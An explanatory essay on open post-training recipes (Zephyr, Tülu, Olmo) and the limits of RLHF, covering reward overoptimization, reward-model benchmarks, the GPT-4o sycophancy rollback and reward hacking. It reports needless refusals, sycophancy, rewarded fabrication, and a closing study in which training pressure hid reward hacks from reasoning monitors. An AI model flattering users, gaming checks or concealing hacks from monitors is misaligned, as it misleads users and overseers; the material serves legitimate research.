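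But using an AI judge makes the results harder to interpret. GPT-4 both chose Zephyr's training examples and scored its test answers, so part of the score may reflect how well the model had learned GPT-4's preferences. Lambert told Castricato that RLHF was very good at matching style, and that a model that matched OpenAI's style would win more often on AlpacaEval. By contrast, Hugging Face's No Robots, a set of instructions and answers by professional writers, improved no benchmark, even though the team thought it was obviously their most valuable data.

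Lambert had just moved to AI2, where the graduate student Hamish Ivison already had DPO code that ran on Google's TPU chips. They applied Zephyr's settings to a model ten times as large and, by Lambert's account, kept the model from the first run. The result, Tülu 2, came out in November 2023. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe training Llama 2 on about 326,000 instruction examples and then applying DPO with UltraFeedback. The DPO stage took about a week for the 70-billion-parameter version.

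DPO raised that model's AlpacaEval win rate from 86.6% to 95.1%, above the 91.2% of one version of GPT-4. Its MT-Bench score rose from 7.49 to 7.89, still far below the 9.18 of the same GPT-4 version. It is hard to believe both comparisons with GPT-4. The average answer also became 40% longer, and the score on a multilingual question-answering test fell from 53.6 to 35.8, probably because nearly all the training data was in English. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed. Ivison and colleagues also found that UltraFeedback contained prompts from TruthfulQA, a truthfulness test on which Zephyr had reported results, and left that test out of their comparisons.

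By the end of 2023, a small team could make a model much more pleasant to talk to using hardware that a university might have, but it knew much less about how to make one better at mathematics.

### Tülu 3 and rewards that a program can check

AI2's next recipe dealt with that problem directly. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) started from Meta's Llama 3.1 and used instruction tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term the team coined. In RLVR, a program checks the model's output. If the answer to a mathematics problem is 96, the model gets a reward for ending with 96 and nothing for ending with 95. If the prompt requires exactly three paragraphs, the program counts them. Lambert had mentioned a similar idea on Latent Space ten months earlier, when he said PPO would suit code because the score could be whether the code ran.

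The team later trained a version with 405 billion parameters and published its scores after each stage:

| Stage | Mathematics (MATH) | Following precise instructions (IFEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 63.4 | 82.4 | 30.4 | 87.7 |
| DPO | 59.9 | 85.0 | 49.8 | 85.5 |
| RLVR | 67.3 | 86.0 | 51.4 | 86.7 |

DPO accounted for most of the improvement in chat but made the model worse at mathematics. RLVR more than made up that loss. RLVR's automated checks can't fully replace preference data, because no program can decide whether a poem is moving.

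The preference data had also improved. UltraFeedback's answers came from other people's models, but many of the new pairs included an answer from Tülu 3's own instruction-tuned version. This was closer to Meta's practice, except that AI2 used an AI judge instead of human annotators.

The 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 averaged 76.2 on the team's tests, ahead of Meta's chat version of the same base model (74.1) and Anthropic's small commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku (75.3). The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 65.1, slightly below Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B at 66.5, although Lambert and colleagues say in their abstract that Tülu 3 surpasses Qwen 2.5. They set aside a second group of tests and didn't look at those scores during development, which makes it easier to tell real progress from tuning to the benchmark. They also reported methods that didn't work.

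### What outsiders can and can't reproduce

AI2 released Tülu 3's weights, training data, code and evaluation tools. This was unusual, since on 20 November 2024 none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes, had public post-training data. Anyone with enough computing power could repeat AI2's post-training, but not Meta's pretraining of the base model, Llama 3.1, because Meta hadn't released the data for it.

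The solution Lambert had described in January 2024 was for AI2 to pretrain its own models, share everything and apply the Tülu recipes to them. Olmo 3, which AI2 released in November 2025 in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters, follows this plan from the pretraining data through instruction tuning, DPO and RLVR. An outsider can now inspect or change any stage of a modern recipe, which was impossible when Lambert gave his talk in March 2023.

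Open projects still lack large sets of human comparisons. The Cognitive Revolution's *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM Post-Training*, an interview with Lambert about Tülu 3, says the team had 10 to 15 people and describes human preference data as too expensive for AI2, even with money from a billionaire's estate. In early 2024 Lambert said that open projects typically used 50,000 to 100,000 preference examples. He guessed that closed models such as Google's Gemini used around 10 million.

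It isn't clear how much better open models would be with such data. Lambert thought that people's preferences carried a fairly weak signal and that human-written instructions were worth more. The lack of data more clearly limits research. Castricato had trained several models on the same preference data, each time leaving out a different random 10%. The models behaved differently, but he could hardly tell which examples were responsible. Outside researchers can repeat that experiment with GPT-4's judgments but not with a million human ones, so they can't find out whether the two kinds of data teach a model different things. In his textbook, Lambert still considers preference data too rich a source to replace easily.

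There is also a case against releasing these models at all. Tunstall and colleagues said they hadn't considered safety, and when Ivison and colleagues gave Zephyr prompts designed to draw out hateful text, 64% of its answers were toxic, compared with none from Llama 2's chat models. The largest Tülu 2 model trained with DPO did almost as well as Llama, so an open model need not be toxic. But its developer can't recall the weights or stop someone from training the refusals away, and methods like DPO, which need little compute, make that easier. Lambert thought that companies almost certainly ran a separate filter on their chatbots' answers, and anyone who downloads a model can leave the filter out. In the conversation with Castricato, he argued for release on the grounds that a model can do well on benchmarks and still behave strangely, and that researchers find this out only when other people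 can use it. That is a good reason to publish research models of Zephyr's size, but it doesn't answer the worry about misuse, which grows as open models become more capable.

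## The limits of RLHF as alignment, late 2023 to 2026

In October 2023, the month he started at AI2, Lambert and his co-authors posted two papers on what could go wrong with RLHF. They wanted to repair the method, and in both papers they worried most about the reward model. Companies tested their chatbots heavily and let outsiders attack them, but rarely released or even described the reward models that had shaped the chatbots' behaviour.

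### What a single score assumes

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the idea of measuring what people want from the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, through Bentham's utilitarianism, to control theory. Reinforcement learning was developed on problems with a clear measure of success, such as using the least energy. RLHF kept the algorithms but replaced that measure with people's choices between texts. Lambert and his coauthors list ten premises behind this step. Four are assumptions that some academic field states openly, and six are "presumptions", habits that developers rarely spell out.

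The first two assumptions are that people have preferences and that one can measure them. Some economists doubt the second, because people also have preferences about their preferences. A person may enjoy flattery and wish they didn't, and a click on the more flattering answer records only the enjoyment. Screen layout also affects what people choose, tastes change, and hours of labelling may shift an annotator's preferences, yet training treats every comparison as independent.

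Pooling the preferences of different people is harder to defend. Lambert and colleagues correctly present the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as a result about one individual, so Lambert's misstatement on Latent Space three months later was probably a slip of the tongue. For groups, they cite impossibility theorems, beginning with Kenneth Arrow's in 1950, which show that no method of combining preferences can meet every fairness condition at once. If three annotators rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle, and a Bradley–Terry reward model would do best by scoring all three answers equally.

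Optimisation can magnify a small majority even when preferences don't form a circle. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one. An accurate reward model scores the blunt answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the starting model wrote both equally often, the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 1 is blunt 60% of the time. With β = 0.1 it is blunt 98% of the time, so the minority's preference almost disappears even though the reward model is accurate. Lambert and colleagues warn that averaging can squash differing beliefs in this way, especially those of underrepresented groups, and ask whether developers should treat disagreement between annotators as noise or as information.

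The practical defence is that any product needs some default, and a model trained with RLHF follows instructions well enough that the outvoted 40% can usually ask for a gentler answer. Lambert and colleagues also suggest letting people choose between models with different preferences, though they expect technical difficulties. Neither remedy helps someone who doesn't know that a vote determined the default.

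### Objective mismatch

The second paper, Lambert and Calandra's *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023), is about engineering. They borrow the term "objective mismatch" from their earlier work on robots. A robot may learn to predict its surroundings more accurately without getting better at its task, because the predictions that improved don't matter for the task. They argue that in RLHF, three measures can fail to improve together: the reward model's accuracy on comparisons it hasn't seen, the reward that the policy earns in training, and the quality of the finished model in tests or in use.

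Their best-known example is Llama 2's chat model, which refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. They also list verbosity, hedging, self-doubt and repeated phrases. If annotators often chose answers with a safety warning, the reward model may score warnings highly in general, and reinforcement learning will then train the chat model to add them where nobody needs them. In an early 2024 revision, they added OpenAI's acknowledgement of "cases of laziness" in ChatGPT.

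Lambert and Calandra also criticise spending extra compute to find stable runs with rising reward, since this selects runs by the reward, which is the measure in doubt. Castricato's advice to start 300 runs and keep the three most promising carries the same risk if developers pick them by reward. DPO removes one source of mismatch by making the policy its own reward model, but developers still have to choose the preference data and decide how to evaluate the result.

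The paper is a position paper with no experiments, so it can't show how much of the trouble comes from mismatch. Needless refusals could also come from instruction tuning, as they did when open-source developers copied evasive text from commercial chatbots. Both October papers also print the reward-model loss with the two scores swapped, so minimising it as written would teach the model to score the losing answer higher.

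Lambert and Calandra thought these problems were worth fixing because RLHF already worked. They called its objective "effective enough to be worth studying and investing heavily in" and cited ChatGPT's success.

### How much optimisation is too much?

OpenAI researchers had already measured one kind of mismatch. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges, who would have cost too much to use throughout training, with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of them. Then they trained a policy to get high scores from a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the same answers.

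At first both scores rose. After a while the proxy score kept rising and the gold score fell, which is over-optimization. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, the gold score under reinforcement learning follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty). The peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, values chosen only for illustration, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of about 7 and is back at its starting level by about 55. Larger proxies and more comparisons both gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance.

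Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one. They found a similar formula using n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

Random error in the proxy can't fully explain the fall. If the proxy score were true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, and both followed a bell curve, half of every gain in the proxy score would be real. The gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall. So the policy must also have been producing answers that the proxy scored wrongly in a more systematic way.

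Gao and colleagues ran nearly all their reinforcement learning experiments without a KL penalty, and the gold score still improved before it declined. Lambert's remark that RLHF "just doesn't work at all" without the penalty was therefore too strong, at least for this set-up. Adding the penalty had an effect like stopping the training early, and it did not raise the policy's gold score for a given amount of drift. The researchers cautioned that this result might depend on their settings.

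DPO has the same problem even though it trains no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score and found that Gao's formula fitted DPO-style methods well. Correcting for answer length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

Better data is the natural remedy, and a 2026 study gives an idea of how far sheer quantity can go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

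√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. They compare training to picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve using noisy information. The best of a million draws is better than the best of ten thousand, but not by much. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million increases √log M by only 22%.

On the simplest reading of the law, Meta's 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 would support an improvement only about 9% larger than Anthropic's 166,000 public ones. That is somewhat reassuring for open-source developers, but the law describes a single fixed dataset. Meta kept collecting comparisons between its newest models' answers, which addresses the drift directly. Aouad and colleagues also recommend that the permitted drift grow with log M. Allowing less drift wastes some of the data, and allowing more risks over-optimization.

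### Testing the reward model itself

In response to the October papers, Lambert's team at AI2 released *RewardBench* (2024), a test for reward models. Each item is a prompt with a better and a worse answer, and a reward model passes if it scores the better answer higher. The items cover chat, reasoning and safety. Some pair correct code with buggy code, and the safety items include harmless requests that a model should answer, which directly tests for the Linux problem.

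By October 2024, RewardBench had the problem Lambert had described. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) compared RewardBench scores with the quality of models after RLHF and found that the correlation had become negative among the top reward models. Developers may have tuned their reward models to the benchmark, or its 2,985 prompts may have become too easy to show the difference between good reward models and very good ones.

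*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to RewardBench, came out in June 2025 with Lambert as the last author. It uses new prompts collected from people instead of reusing those from other tests. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes its 1,865 cases, which cover factuality, focus, mathematics, precise instructions, safety and ties. Most have one good answer and three bad ones. Reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the first version. Part of the drop comes from choosing among four answers instead of two, which lowers the success rate of a random guess from 50% to 25%. A reward model that beats each bad answer 90% of the time would beat all three only 73% of the time if its errors were independent.

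Malik and colleagues report that the new scores are highly correlated with performance in later use, which would fix the first version's main flaw. They also say that progress in evaluation hasn't made reward models correspondingly more useful, and that simpler direct methods reportedly work better in many cases. Other groups have built more specialised tests. RM-Bench, described in the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), checks whether a reward model's scores reflect small changes in content without being biased by style. Tests that use a fixed set of answers can still miss reward model errors that optimising a policy for high scores would expose.

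### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The rollout finished on 25 April and OpenAI began to reverse it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The usual tests of behaviour looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to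 launch based on the users' response.

This fits the October papers closely, but it is worse than the over-optimization in Gao's experiments. The gold model in those experiments gave the over-optimized answers low scores, whereas actual users tried this model and approved of it. A more accurate model of their immediate reactions would not have prevented the problem, because those reactions were a poor guide. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) preserves OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also concedes that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference", which is the pooling problem again.

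The episode also supports a case for RLHF. By OpenAI's account, another reward signal had been restraining the flattery, so the fault was in how the company weighted its signals and could be corrected. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to treat concerns about behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the metrics look good. But it called its diagnosis an early assessment and published no experiment showing how much the thumbs-up reward contributed.

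### Approval and honesty

In July 2023, three months before Lambert's papers, Gilbert co-wrote a more serious objection, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023). The paper separates problems that better RLHF might solve from those that RLHF can't solve alone. In the second group, the two that matter most for safety are that people can't reliably judge work beyond their own ability, and that teaching a model to win approval doesn't by itself make it honest.

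Suppose annotators compare an honest "I don't know" with a confident made-up answer. They recognize the made-up answer 25% of the time and always reject it when they do. In the other 75% of comparisons, they choose it 80% of the time because it looks more helpful, so it wins 0.75 × 0.8 = 60% of comparisons overall. A reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will score the made-up answer higher, and a million more comparisons from the same annotators will only make that score more certain. This error is in the data from the start, unlike over-optimization, which comes from drifting too far from good data.

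Lambert tended to choose on style when he labelled answers himself, which supports the objection. The best counter-evidence is that InstructGPT made up less information than GPT-3 in tasks based on a supplied text. Annotators can check those answers against the text, so careful annotation can reward honesty. Annotation becomes less effective as answers get harder to check, and more capable models produce more work that is hard to check.

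Lambert and Calandra have a more modest goal, and use "alignment" to mean that a model follows its users' instructions safely and helpfully. RLHF has clearly made progress towards that, and better data can reduce faults such as needless refusals. Casper and colleagues want to know whether people could trust the model when nobody can check it. A model's popularity with users is weak evidence of that, and looks even weaker after GPT-4o.

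Lambert told Castricato that RLHF is very good at matching style. Tülu 2, where DPO improved chat scores but hardly anything else, is evidence that it may do little more. Safety is harder to dismiss as style. Zephyr often wrote hateful text on request and Llama 2's chat models didn't, which is a difference in substance. But preference training may not deserve all the credit, since the largest Tülu 3 model's safety score was highest after instruction tuning and fell by two points after DPO. "Mainly style" is a fair description of what DPO did in AI2's open models, but too narrow for RLHF in general.

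### What verifiable rewards escape

RLVR, which rewards a model for passing a program's check, avoids some of these objections completely. Whether the answer to a sum is 96 doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so there are no preferences to pool and no annotators to flatter. A program can also confirm some results that an annotator couldn't, if someone knows how to write the check. Lambert and Calandra had noted in 2023 that researchers were starting to use the results of running code as feedback, and described this as an early solution to the problem of specifying a reward.

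Training against a check still assumes that a higher score means better behaviour. If the check only counts paragraphs, nonsense with the right number of paragraphs gets full marks. A program can pass its tests by recognising the test inputs, and a lucky guess scores as well as a sound derivation. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns the reward in a way its designers didn't intend. The model has no learned proxy to fool, but it can still exploit any gap between the check and the real goal. Developers also can't use a check to decide whose idea of a kind or tactful answer a chatbot should follow, so they still need preference judgments for much of what it does.

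Honesty isn't part of the reward either, and training on a model's written reasoning can make its shortcuts harder to see. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 with a post by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and the longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed an existing small training run to estimate the effect of applying training pressure directly to the reasoning. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by about 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

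In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, which Google takes as evidence that the direct pressure caused the decline. The first run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Anyone monitoring that run by reading the reasoning would have thought hacking was becoming rarer.
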